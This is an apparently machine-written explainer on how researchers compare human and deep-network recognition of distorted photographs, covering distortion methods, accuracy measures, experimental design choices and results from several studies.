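# Comparing human and machine visual recognition under image distortion

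## What is being compared, and why distortion matters

Researchers who compare human and machine visual recognition show the same kinds of photographs to people and to computer programs, and count how often each names the object correctly. Much of this work studies distortion, a controlled change to an image, such as noise, blur or reduced contrast, that makes the object harder to recognize without changing the correct answer. People and programs often score about equally on clear photographs, but their scores can differ on distorted ones. Which of them scores higher depends on the kind of distortion, its strength (the distortion level) and the images used to train the program.

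Suppose a person and a program are each shown three versions of a photograph of a cat and must label each one by choosing from the same sixteen words, including "cat". The first version is clear. The second has a light grain, like a phone picture taken in a dim room. The third is so heavily speckled that little is visible except a dark shape with two points for ears. Both will probably label the clear version correctly, though people make mistakes even there. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), three observers saw undistorted colour photographs for a fifth of a second each, and they chose "cat" for only 77.5% of the cats and "dog" for another 11.7%. For the two noisy versions, whether the person or the program labels the cat correctly depends a great deal on which program is tested.

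### What a classifier takes in and gives out

The program is an image classifier, and its input is a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has three values per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In an example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, the classifier turns those 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The classifier computes the scores using weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how much each input counts towards each score. The simplest design, a linear classifier, has one weight for every input in every class, so ten classes need 30,720 weights. Each class's score is the weighted sum of the inputs. Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums, with a further simple operation between layers, and can have many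 millions of weights.

A linear classifier shows how noise can change an answer. If x is the pixel values of a photograph and w is the weights of the class "cat", the score for "cat" is w·x. Noise adds a small random number to each pixel, and if n is those numbers, the score becomes w·x + w·n. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation σ, then the gap between the scores for "cat" and "dog" shifts by a random amount whose standard deviation is σ times the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. The answer flips when the shift favors the lower-scoring class and is larger than the original gap. Photographs with a narrow gap therefore tend to be misclassified under light noise, and those with a wide gap only under heavier noise, which is one reason accuracy over a large collection falls gradually. Deep networks do not follow such a simple formula.

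During training, the program classifies labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its weights in small steps to reduce the errors. This takes a lot of images. ImageNet, a standard collection, has 1.2 million in 1,000 categories. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) explains that very few people train an entire network from scratch. Most adapt one that has already been trained on a large collection.

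Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, in this field usually on distorted images. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, for example, Dodge and Karam (2017) took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, replaced the last layer with one for ten breeds of dog, and trained that layer on 250 clean photographs. Then they fine-tuned separate versions for noise and for blur. In each training batch, they distorted half the images at random strengths and left the other half clean, so that the network would still recognize clean images well.

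Accuracy is the share of images that a person or a program labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With sixteen categories, the usual number in these experiments, the chance level is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With Dodge and Karam's ten breeds, it is 10%. A score of 12% is therefore nearly double the chance level with sixteen categories but barely above it with ten. Strong enough distortion reduces both people and programs to guessing, which leaves no difference in accuracy to compare.

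An image is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the images the model trained on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), while the relation between an image and its correct label, P(Y|X), stays the same. A noisy photograph of a cat was out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. It mostly is not for a web-scale model, which trains on hundreds of millions of web images or more, because the web is full of grainy and blurred pictures. Li and colleagues easily found images resembling the standard test distortions in LAION-400M, a collection of web images.

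Xu, Dickens and colleagues point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) that humans have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience, so "unfamiliar" has no clear meaning for them. Anyone who claims that people handle unfamiliar images better or worse than machines do therefore has to say whether the images are unfamiliar to the people, the machines, or both.

### How an average can hide a change of lead

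Suppose a person and a machine classify photographs at four levels of noise, with the same number of photographs at each level. The accuracies here are invented.

| Distortion level | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 86% |
| Slight | 84% | 80% |
| Moderate | 50% | 56% |
| Strong | 22% | 30% |
| Average | 63% | 63% |

The person and the machine have equal averages but differ at every noise level. The machine leads by ten points on clear images and by four on slightly noisy ones. The person leads by six points under moderate noise and by eight under strong noise.

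Worse, the average depends on which noise levels the experimenter chose, so the ranking can change even when accuracy at each level stays the same. Without the clear images, the person scores higher, by 55.3% to 52%. The machine scores higher, by 76.7% to 74%, if the clear images are kept and the strongly noisy ones are left out.

The remedy is to plot an accuracy curve for each side, showing its accuracy at each distortion level. In the example, the machine's curve starts higher and falls faster. The crossover level is the distortion level at which the curves meet and the lead changes sides, though some pairs of curves never cross. If the four levels correspond to noise widths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, straight lines between the points cross at a width of 0.14, where both sides score 70.4%. Geirhos and colleagues describe the typical curve as s-shaped, however, so the true crossing could lie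 elsewhere between the tested widths of 0.1 and 0.2.

This kind of reversal also occurs in real data. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network called VGG-16, which scored 89.91% without noise, compared with 80.50% for people. At a noise width of 0.1, the network scored 44.02% and people scored 75.13%.

Xu and colleagues make a related objection to pooling, which is that a single figure for a distortion type hides how much the difficulty varies within it. They reanalysed a widely used set of human results that covers 65 combinations of distortion type and level. Human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted images in 7 of these combinations, and was not significantly above chance in 11. An average over all 65 therefore mixes distortions that hardly affect people with distortions that leave them doing little better than guessing. When Xu and colleagues plotted the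 levels separately, models typically did better on nearly clear images, and people often did better under strong low-pass filtering, a blur that removes fine detail.

### Three questions in one

"Are people or machines better at recognising distorted images?" runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others:

- At a given distortion level, which side is more accurate?
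- Do people and machines fail on the same images?
- Would a person and a machine together do better than either alone?

Overall accuracy is enough to tell whether people or machines do better at a given level of distortion. To tell whether they fail on the same images, a researcher needs both sides' answers to each image. Suppose a person and a machine each get 60 of 100 images right. Their accuracies would be the same whether they miss the same 40 images, miss independently and both fail on about 16, or never both fail on the same image.

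Even a small overlap does not guarantee a good team, because the team still needs a way to choose whose answer to accept. A crude rule, based only on the accuracy curves, is to use whichever side is more accurate at each distortion level. In the invented table, this would raise the average from 63% to 66.5%. A finer rule chooses image by image. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) tested a rule that kept the machine's answer when its confidence was high and replaced it with a person's when its confidence was low. Adding a less accurate person in this way raised accuracy more than adding a second, more accurate machine.

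### From CAPTCHAs to deep networks

Some of the earlier interest in the human advantage came from computer security. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from automated programs, so it should be easy for people and hard for machines. *IMAGINATION* (Datta, Li and Wang, 2005) proposed using distorted photographs. According to *Researchers stay step ahead of bots with image-based CAPTCHA*, the user first clicked on the centre of one picture in a composite of several, then chose the right caption for a photograph from a list. The same three researchers, at Penn State, tested the idea at length in *Exploiting the Human-Machine Gap in Image Recognition for Designing CAPTCHAs* (2009). They varied the type and strength of the distortions and looked for those that made recognition harder for machines without affecting people. They measured human recognition with a user study. The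 machines were image-retrieval and matching algorithms, which compare a picture with stored ones, not deep networks. According to Penn State's news release, *Machines can't replicate human image recognition, yet* (2009), the range of human users was limited, and Wang allowed that machines might one day catch up.

Machines had already matched people on a narrower task, reading single warped letters and digits of the kind used in text CAPTCHAs. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) trained a neural network on 90,000 characters for each of seven kinds of warping or clutter, and asked 44 employees of a large software company to read characters under the same conditions. The network equalled or beat the people in all seven experiments, and its lead was largest where the distortion was strong. Under small-scale warping, people read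 well at the two milder levels and poorly at the two stronger ones, while the network still read over 96% of the characters at the strongest level.

That is the reverse of the pattern in the invented table. The task was easier than naming objects in photographs, since each image held a single character in a roughly known place. The network had also been trained on the exact distortions used in the test, which probably explains more of the reversal. Training data matters just as much in the later studies, and results reported without it are hard to interpret.

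Comparisons of people and deep networks on distorted photographs became more common in 2017, when Dodge and Karam, and separately Geirhos and colleagues, found that people were much better at recognizing noisy images. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on distortions chosen to be new even to models trained on web-scale data.

### Cameras outside the laboratory

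Cameras often produce distorted images. Dodge and Karam list some causes: sensors add noise in low light, camera movement blurs the picture, and data lost in transmission can leave whole regions missing. Fog lowers contrast, and heavy compression leaves visible artefacts. Deciding whether a person should check the reports from a roadside or security camera's software requires knowing the accuracy at each distortion level that occurs in that camera's images, weighted by how often that level occurs.

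In the invented table, the sensible choice between the person and the machine depends on how the distortion levels are weighted. A daytime camera might produce 70% clear images, 20% slightly noisy ones and 10% moderately noisy ones. The machine would get 89% of them right and the person about 82%. A night camera might produce 10% clear images, 20% slightly noisy ones, 40% moderately noisy ones and 30% strongly noisy ones. The person would then get 56% right and the machine 53%.

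Real images can also have several distortions at once. A picture taken in the dark can have noise, low contrast, and motion blur from the longer exposure that dim light often requires. Dodge and Karam report from their earlier work that networks fine-tuned on one type of distortion do not easily generalise to others, so a network fine-tuned on noise may be no better at handling the blur in the same picture.

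## Making distorted images and testing people and machines on them

Blur smooths away fine detail and noise adds false detail, which helps explain why a network fine-tuned on one may do no better on the other. To produce either distortion, researchers apply a fixed operation to the pixel values of a clear photograph, with a parameter that sets the strength. They then show the result to people and networks. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes these methods in the most detail. For that paper, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues altered photographs in twelve ways, using pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

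### Adding noise

Uniform noise adds a random number to each pixel, with every value between −w and w equally likely, where the width w is the parameter. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the software clips any sum above 1 to 1 and any sum below 0 to 0. To leave room for the noise, the researchers first turned the photographs grey and cut their contrast to 30%, which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65. Clipping can then occur only when the width exceeds 0.35. The software clipped 17.2% of pixels at a width of 0.6 and 44.4% at 0.9.

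Even the zero-noise images in this series are therefore pale and grey. Xu and colleagues reanalysed later human results obtained with the same recipe and found that accuracy on the zero-noise images already differed significantly from accuracy on undistorted ones.

The random numbers in Gaussian noise come from a bell curve, so small changes are common and large ones are rare. The parameter is the curve's standard deviation, σ. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used five values of σ from 40 to 200, presumably on the common scale where white is 255.

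Another method blends the photograph with noise. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, made a separate image of pure noise, N, and mixed it with the photograph, S, to give the test image, T:

T = r·S + (1 − r)·N

The weight r is the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio, which runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the photograph). If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the photograph and 100 in the noise image, a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140. In terms of the two weights, the more familiar signal-to-noise ratio is r/(1 − r), which is 1 when r is 0.5, 3 when r is 0.75, and grows without limit as the noise disappears.

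Lowering r both fades the photograph and strengthens the noise, whereas the uniform-noise method keeps the photograph at 30% contrast throughout. In the first experiment by Jang and colleagues, people saw images at ten values of r from 0.05 to 0.75. The range stopped at 0.75 because a pilot study had shown that human accuracy reached its ceiling by that point.

### Blur, high-pass filtering and contrast

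Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A cloudless sky has mostly low spatial frequencies, and a cat's whiskers have high ones. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, weighted by a bell curve so that nearer pixels count more. The curve's standard deviation, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps gradual changes in brightness, so researchers also call it low-pass filtering. The strongest blur in the 2018 experiments had a standard deviation of 40 pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide.

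High-pass filtering keeps the edges and fine texture that blur removes. The software blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original, and adds a constant to bring the average back to mid-grey. The parameter is again the width of the blur, but here a smaller number means a stronger distortion. A very narrow blur barely changes the copy, so subtracting it leaves almost nothing, and at 0.4 pixels the result is close to plain grey.

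Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the new value at contrast level c is c × (old value) + (1 − c)/2. At 10% contrast, white falls to 0.55 and black rises to 0.45. At 1%, all pixel values lie between 0.495 and 0.505, which covers about four of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

Low-contrast images have so few grey levels that even the file format can affect recognition. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* first used low-contrast images saved as JPEGs, a format that discards some information to save space. The networks did better on average with PNG, which discards almost nothing. Three of the original participants repeated the experiment with PNG files and also improved, by 2.68 percentage points on average.

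### Phase noise and eidolons

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). Edges appear where many patterns line up. Phase noise shifts each phase by a random amount between −w and w degrees, then converts the patterns back into a picture. The amplitudes stay the same, but the patterns no longer line up, so the picture loses its shapes. When the width w is 180 degrees, the phases are completely random.

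The remaining amplitudes may still reveal a little about a photograph's category. People in the data that Xu and colleagues reanalysed scored significantly above chance even at 180 degrees. Jang and colleagues had guarded against this when they made phase-scrambled noise, a cloudy image that they blended with an intact photograph using the ratio r. They combined random phases with the average amplitudes of all 800 photographs in their test, since the amplitudes of a single photograph might hint at its category. Phase noise distorts the photograph itself, while phase-scrambled noise is a separate image mixed into it. The names are easy to confuse, particularly as Xu and colleagues call phase noise "phase scrambling".

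Eidolons are made with a software toolbox by the vision researcher Jan Koenderink and colleagues, and they look like pictures whose parts have slipped out of place. In their 2017 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe them as an attempt to evoke how objects look in peripheral vision. A parameter called reach sets the strength of the distortion, and another, called coherence, sets how local structure relates to the overall layout. At a coherence of 1, local structure survives even when the layout falls apart, and at 0 the disarray is completely incoherent. Geirhos and colleagues used coherences of 1, 0.3 and 0, which they call eidolon I, II and III. They picked 0.3 informally because those images looked to them about halfway between the extremes.

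### Why the parameters cannot be compared

The levels below are from the 2018 experiments. The last column comes from Xu and colleagues' reanalysis of later human results on the same distortions.

| Distortion | Parameter | Levels, mildest to strongest | First level at which people were not significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Width of noise | 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 |
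| Low-pass filtering | Blur in pixels | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 40 | 40 |
| High-pass filtering | Subtracted blur in pixels | ∞, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.55, 0.45, 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Contrast reduction | Contrast in percent | 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3, 1 | 1 |
| Phase noise | Width in degrees | 0, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180 | None |
| Eidolon I | Reach | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 128 |
| Eidolon II | Reach | Same as eidolon I | 32 |
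| Eidolon III | Reach | Same as eidolon I | 64 |

Distortion strengths measured in degrees, pixels and percentages have no common scale. Level numbers are not comparable either, since the fifth level of one distortion may not be as hard as the fifth level of another. Xu and colleagues found that a low-pass blur of 5 pixels, a high-pass filter of 1 pixel and an eidolon I reach of 8 lowered human accuracy by similar amounts, although the images look very different.

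Even two kinds of noise are hard to compare. Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so a width of 0.1 gives about 0.058. But the photograph under the noise has only 30% of its original contrast, so relative to the picture, the noise is as strong as noise with a standard deviation of 0.19 on a full-contrast photograph, or about 49 on the scale where white is 255. This is somewhat stronger than the mildest noise that Dodge and Karam used.

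Using the same parameter for two kinds of noise does not guarantee that they are comparable. Jang and colleagues used the same ratio for Gaussian noise and phase-scrambled noise but did not match the two for power or local contrast, and they acknowledge that other ways of making the noise might change how the ratios correspond. Because such changes would alter the images for both people and networks, it is safer to compare people with networks than to claim that one kind of noise is inherently harder.

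Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Some average over all levels, while others choose levels that look about equally severe. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of distorted test images, adjusts for difficulty using the errors of a reference network, but Xu and colleagues object that this scale reflects the quirks of that network. Li and colleagues tuned the five levels of each distortion in LAION-C so that the strongest level reduced the accuracy of either people or one particular network to chance. This gives the distortions similar ranges but does not make their intermediate levels equivalent.

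### A scale based on human difficulty

In 2026 Xu and colleagues proposed measuring a distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. They took their data from 14 of the 17 image sets in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021). Each combination of distortion and level had data from four people, and the baseline was 28 accuracies on undistorted images.

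Human accuracy did not differ significantly from the baseline in 7 of the 65 combinations, and it was significantly above chance in 54. The seven were the slightest blur, the slightest phase noise, sketches, rotations by 90 and 270 degrees, and eidolon I at reaches of 2 and 4. With only four people per combination, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that these distortions were harmless. Accuracy did differ significantly for eidolon I at a reach of 1, which is hard to explain except as luck because that distortion is even milder.

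Tests like these can show which distortions lower scores, but they are poor at ranking distortions by severity. In 39 of the 65 combinations, the comparison with the baseline gave the same p-value, 0.00154. Presumably all four people scored below every baseline result in these cases, and a rank-based test gives the same p-value however far below the baseline the scores fall. Ranking the distortions requires measuring the size of the drop.

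The measure that Xu and colleagues chose has two steps. First, each person's accuracy a becomes a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

Accuracies on clear images cluster just below 100%, and the logit transform spreads them out. On the logit scale, a rise from 89% to 99% is about six times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. The baseline accuracies passed tests for a normal distribution only after this transform.

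The second step is Glass's delta, a standard measure of effect size:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

The standard deviation comes only from the undistorted images, so every distortion is measured on the same scale. If it also came from the distorted images, a distortion on which people varied a lot would look milder than it was.

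Suppose that people score 95% on undistorted images and 60% on distorted ones, and that the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 0.41, so Δ = (0.41 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −5.1, which means that human performance is about five standard deviations below its undistorted level. In the real data, the undistorted mean was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. With those values, an accuracy of 60% scores −6.2 and random guessing scores about −17. The scores depend heavily on how much people differ on undistorted images, so a more varied group of participants would make the same distortion look milder.

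Finally, the researchers looked for natural groups among the scores. They used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the scores as coming from several overlapping bell curves and estimates where each curve lies. Two standard criteria, both of which penalise unnecessary curves, favoured four. The researchers call the groups regimes:

- Reference: undistorted images and very lightly distorted ones.
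- Near: accuracy is moderately lower.
- Far: a transitional zone where accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions.
- Extreme: people do no better than chance.

The full names are near-, far- and extreme-OOD (out-of-distribution). OOD here means far from normal human performance, regardless of what images a model was trained on. The far regime is the least well defined. Xu and colleagues suspect that too few of the tested levels fell within it, so testing different levels might well move its boundaries.

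Every score comes from human accuracy, so two distortions with the same score are equally hard for people but may differ greatly in difficulty for a network. In the 2017 experiments, for instance, noise of width 0.1 lowered the accuracy of the network VGG-16 far more than it lowered people's. The scale also doesn't show whether a machine was trained on a distortion.

Xu and colleagues exclude the extreme regime when they compare errors, on the grounds that the images hold little or nothing recognisable. That makes sense for their purpose, because errors made by guessing have no pattern to compare. But an image that people can't recognise may still hold information that a machine can use. In the 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people were at chance on images with 1% contrast, while VGG-16 got 17.5% right. A comparison of accuracy should therefore include these images.

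### From image to answer

A trial in the 2017 and 2018 experiments lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a patch of random noise for another 200 milliseconds. For the last 1,500 milliseconds, the screen showed sixteen icons, and the person clicked on one. If they clicked more than once, the last click counted. A trial without a click counted as an error, which happened in 1.91% of trials on average in the 2018 experiments. Networks always produce an answer, so this rule lowers only people's accuracy, by about two percentage points at most.

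The patch of noise, called a mask, is meant to stop the brain from processing the image after it disappears. The networks in these experiments are feedforward, meaning that information passes through them once, from input to output. The brain also has feedback connections, and Geirhos and colleagues wanted to limit their influence so that they would be comparing similar kinds of processing.

People and networks also name objects at different levels of detail. Networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 narrow categories, including over a hundred dog breeds, but people shown a German shepherd generally just say "dog". The researchers therefore used WordNet, a database of how words relate, to group ImageNet categories under the sixteen everyday words used as answers. Five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six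 are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard).

A network's output is a list of 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1. To turn these into one of sixteen answers, the researchers discarded the probabilities of all categories outside the sixteen groups, added up the rest within each group, and chose the group with the largest total. A network that strongly favours "violin" must therefore give its best guess among the sixteen, much as a person must when there is no violin icon on the screen.

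Probabilities can also be averaged within each group instead of summed, and this can change the answer. Suppose a network gives 0.004 to each of 100 dog breeds and 0.06 to each of five kinds of cat. The sums are 0.40 for dogs and 0.30 for cats, so the answer is "dog". The averages are 0.004 for dogs and 0.06 for cats, so the answer is "cat". Li and colleagues average so that a group does not gain from having many members. They credit the method to the 2018 paper, although that paper describes a sum. The choice probably matters most when a network spreads its probability over many classes, as networks often do on heavily distorted images. Jang and colleagues avoided the issue by using sixteen specific categories, such as "tabby cat" and "hare", and taking the one with the highest probability.

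Li and colleagues also use sixteen groups, but different ones, including "fruit", "snake" and "timekeeping". A score of 70% in their study is therefore not directly comparable to 70% in an earlier one, although the chance level is the same in both.

### How long people look

Dodge and Karam showed each image for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. They had set no limit in an earlier online study. Geirhos and colleagues used 200 milliseconds in their 2017, 2018 and 2021 studies, and Jang and colleagues chose the same duration. Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds, followed by another 2 seconds to answer.

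The researchers deliberately show people each image only briefly, which limits how well they do. A feedforward network gets one pass through the image, so a single glance seems the fairest human equivalent. It is disputed how well a brief display isolates feedforward processing, and the 2018 paper cites a critic of the idea. In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues also accept that people might do better with more time. When they compare the best models with people, they specify "human feedforward performance".

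Such a short viewing time seriously limits how far the results apply in practice. Someone checking pictures from a security camera can usually look for as long as necessary, and a machine that beats people who get only 200 milliseconds may not beat people who have more time. The study by Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds, which is enough for several eye movements, so lack of time is a much weaker explanation for any machine lead there.

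The difficulty of the task depends on the mask as well as the display time. Dodge and Karam showed images for 100 milliseconds, followed by a plain fixation cross, so people may have kept processing each image after it vanished. This is not necessarily a harder test than 200 milliseconds with a mask. Partway through the 2018 experiments, the researchers multiplied the mask's pixel values by four to make it more effective. People saw noisy images with the weaker mask and blurred images with the stronger one, which makes comparisons between blur and noise in that study slightly harder to interpret.

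### Practice, feedback and repeated attempts

People usually get some practice first, at least to learn where the icons are. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues taught participants the task without training them on the distortions. They completed 320 practice trials on undistorted images, in which the correct category lit up each time and a beep marked every mistake. In the experiment itself, they saw only their average score after each block of 80 trials, and they could earn a bonus of up to €15 for doing well.

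People may get used to a distortion over a thousand or more trials, even if nobody tells them which answers were right. Networks cannot, because researchers freeze their weights during the test. Jang and colleagues cite research showing that adults can become much better at telling faces apart in noise over several training sessions. Scores from people who are new to a distortion therefore probably understate what an experienced person could do.

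Dodge and Karam used a procedure that favours anyone whose guesses vary. To save time, they showed each image at its strongest distortion first. If the person got it right, Dodge and Karam assumed success at all the milder levels. If not, the image came back later with less distortion. They tested networks in the same way. With eight categories and five distorted levels, a person who guessed afresh each time would be right at least once for 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%, of the images, and would get credit for all of them at the mildest distorted level. A network that always gave the same answer would score 12.5% at every level. Dodge and Karam report that networks trained only on clean images did tend towards a single answer under strong distortion. People were surely not guessing at the mild levels, so the true effect is smaller than this, but it still favours them.

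### In the laboratory or online

Geirhos and colleagues argue for laboratory testing in their 2021 study. After checking everyone's eyesight, they tested a few people on many images each, in a darkened room, with a calibrated screen at a fixed distance and millisecond-accurate timing. Online participants use their own screens at whatever distance suits them, and they may be looking after children at the same time. Any of these conditions can lower human accuracy, so an online study is more likely to favour the machine. The screen matters most at low contrast, where a poor monitor may not show the difference between similar greys.

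The weakness of laboratory experiments is that they often test a few similar people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, each experiment had between three and six participants, all of them students aged 19 to 28. One was an author of the paper, who took part in everything except the eidolon experiments. Such a group can show how well attentive young people with good eyesight perform, but it gives little idea of how much people in general vary. A large online sample would be better for that, provided the researchers could separate the effects of poor vision from those of poor screens.

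### Who has seen the distortion before

Dodge and Karam argue that it is unfair to test networks trained only on clean photographs, because people may well have seen distorted images before. They argue that a fair comparison requires fine-tuning the network on the distortion first. Some evidence on human learning supports them. Jang and colleagues cite research in which children became considerably better at recognising objects in pixelated noise between the ages of three and five, and adults did better still. If experience helps make human vision robust, a network without that experience is at a disadvantage that has little to do with its design.

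Geirhos and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2018 paper. They point out that people in their experiments recognised objects well despite clearly never having seen many of the exact distortions before. Similarly, someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still make out what is happening at a carnival parade. People must therefore have a more general ability, which a network lacks if it needs training on each new distortion. Fine-tuning would then hide the difference that the researchers want to measure.

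The strength of each argument depends on the distortion. Everyone has seen grainy, blurred and washed-out pictures, so Dodge and Karam's objection is strong for noise, blur and low contrast. Hardly anyone has seen phase noise or an eidolon outside a vision laboratory, so when people recognize objects despite those distortions, they do seem to be using a general ability.

Web-scale models may score well on blurred or noisy images because such images are common in their training data. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2021 that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images, had probably seen plenty of grey and low-contrast pictures, though few if any eidolons. Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions so artificial that even web-scale collections would rarely contain them. It is less clear whether these are equally new to people, since one of them rebuilds a photograph out of many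 small pictures, and posters of that kind are common.

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the question it is meant to answer. A company choosing software for a foggy road should test a network fine-tuned on fog, because that is what it would use in practice. It should compare that network with staff who are used to foggy pictures. A scientist studying how vision copes with the unexpected needs distortions that are new to both the people and the network. None of these studies trained people on a distortion as thoroughly as researchers train networks, so there is little evidence on how a trained person compares with a trained network.

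### Which human

"Human accuracy" usually means the average participant's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues plot that average, with bars showing the range from the worst participant to the best. Li and colleagues also compare the best models with the best human observers, a harder standard to meet.

The best person's score is partly luck. Suppose that 19 people, the number in Li and colleagues' study, would each get 60% right in the long run. If each sees 100 images, chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of the 19 will typically score about 69%. The gap grows with fewer images per person. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 trials, or 600 per person, which is only 20 for each combination of distortion and level if everyone saw all 30 combinations. The top score among their 58 models will also be partly luck, but much less so, because a model can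 classify thousands of images at each level. Using the best person as the benchmark therefore makes a machine's lead more convincing and a human lead less convincing.

A majority vote could raise the human baseline further. If three people are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors and wrong answers spread evenly over the other fifteen categories, a vote with ties settled at random is right about 74% of the time. Real people tend to get some of the same images wrong, which reduces the gain. None of these studies uses a vote as its human baseline. The closest is a rule that Dodge and Karam used to choose examples of images that people found easy, which required at least 90% of participants to be right, meaning all of them when there were eight. A vote is a sensible baseline if several people would look at each picture in practice, but otherwise it overstates human performance.

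## Networks trained on clean images against people

Most comparisons between 2017 and 2021 found that people recognised distorted photographs better than networks did. These networks were trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of mostly clear, well-focused pictures. Models trained on far larger web collections have since produced different results. The older studies still matter because they measured the human lead at each level of distortion, and several also tested whether training on distorted images would remove it.

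Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Dodge and Karam, a 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues, its successor *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, and *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* by Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021).

| Study | People | Test photographs | Distortions | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, first study | 15, online, no time limit | 200, of ten dog breeds | Gaussian noise and blur, five levels each | VGG16, Inception v3, ResNet-50 |
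| Dodge and Karam, second study | 8, in a laboratory, 100 ms displays | 160, of eight easy categories such as dolphin and llama | Gaussian noise and blur, five levels each | VGG16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | 3 to 5 per experiment | 1,280 per person and session, sixteen categories | Greyscale, contrast, uniform noise, eidolons | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 |
| *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* | 3 to 6 per experiment | 1,120 or 1,280 per person and session, sixteen categories | Twelve, at two to eight levels | GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 |
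| Jang and colleagues | 20 | 800, of sixteen categories | Gaussian and phase-scrambled noise, ten levels each | Eight, from AlexNet to ResNet-152 |

The five studies are not fully independent. The 2018 study includes the noise, contrast and eidolon experiments from 2017, so the same handful of students in Tübingen supplied the human results for both.

Both of those studies also took their test photographs from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted originals. This probably raised the networks' scores, at least on clean images. People still did better on the distorted versions, so these results, if anything, understate the human lead. Dodge and Karam's first study and the one by Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by using ImageNet's validation images, which the networks had not trained on.

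### Noise

People had their clearest lead on noisy images. In the 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, VGG-16 was nine points ahead of people on noise-free images but 31 points behind them at a noise width of 0.1. The two were probably equally accurate at a width close to 0.03, because VGG-16 was still about as accurate at that width as people were without any noise. Noise of that width changes each pixel by at most 3% of the range from black to white.

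Of the other two networks, only GoogLeNet scored higher than people on noise-free images, at 81.70% against 80.50%. With only 800 human answers per noise level, that gap could easily be due to chance. AlexNet scored 70.00%. At a noise width of 0.1, GoogLeNet fell to 34.02% and AlexNet to 19.29%. By 0.35, the accuracy of all three networks was at chance level, while people still got 45.6% right.

The researchers also looked for the noise widths at which people and networks were about equally accurate, which gives another measure of the gap:

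| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| About 17% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At the same accuracy, people could cope with noise three to six times as wide as the networks could. This may slightly understate people's ability, because the experiment mixed all the noise levels in random order, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that people tend to do better when the images at one level come in a block.

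Jang and colleagues measured the gap with more people and more networks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies of each person and each network, and used it to find the threshold, the ratio r of signal to signal plus noise at which accuracy reached 50%. A lower threshold means that less of the photograph has to be present in the mixture to reach that accuracy.

| Noise | People's average threshold | Networks' average threshold |
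|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Phase-scrambled | 0.315 | 0.446 |

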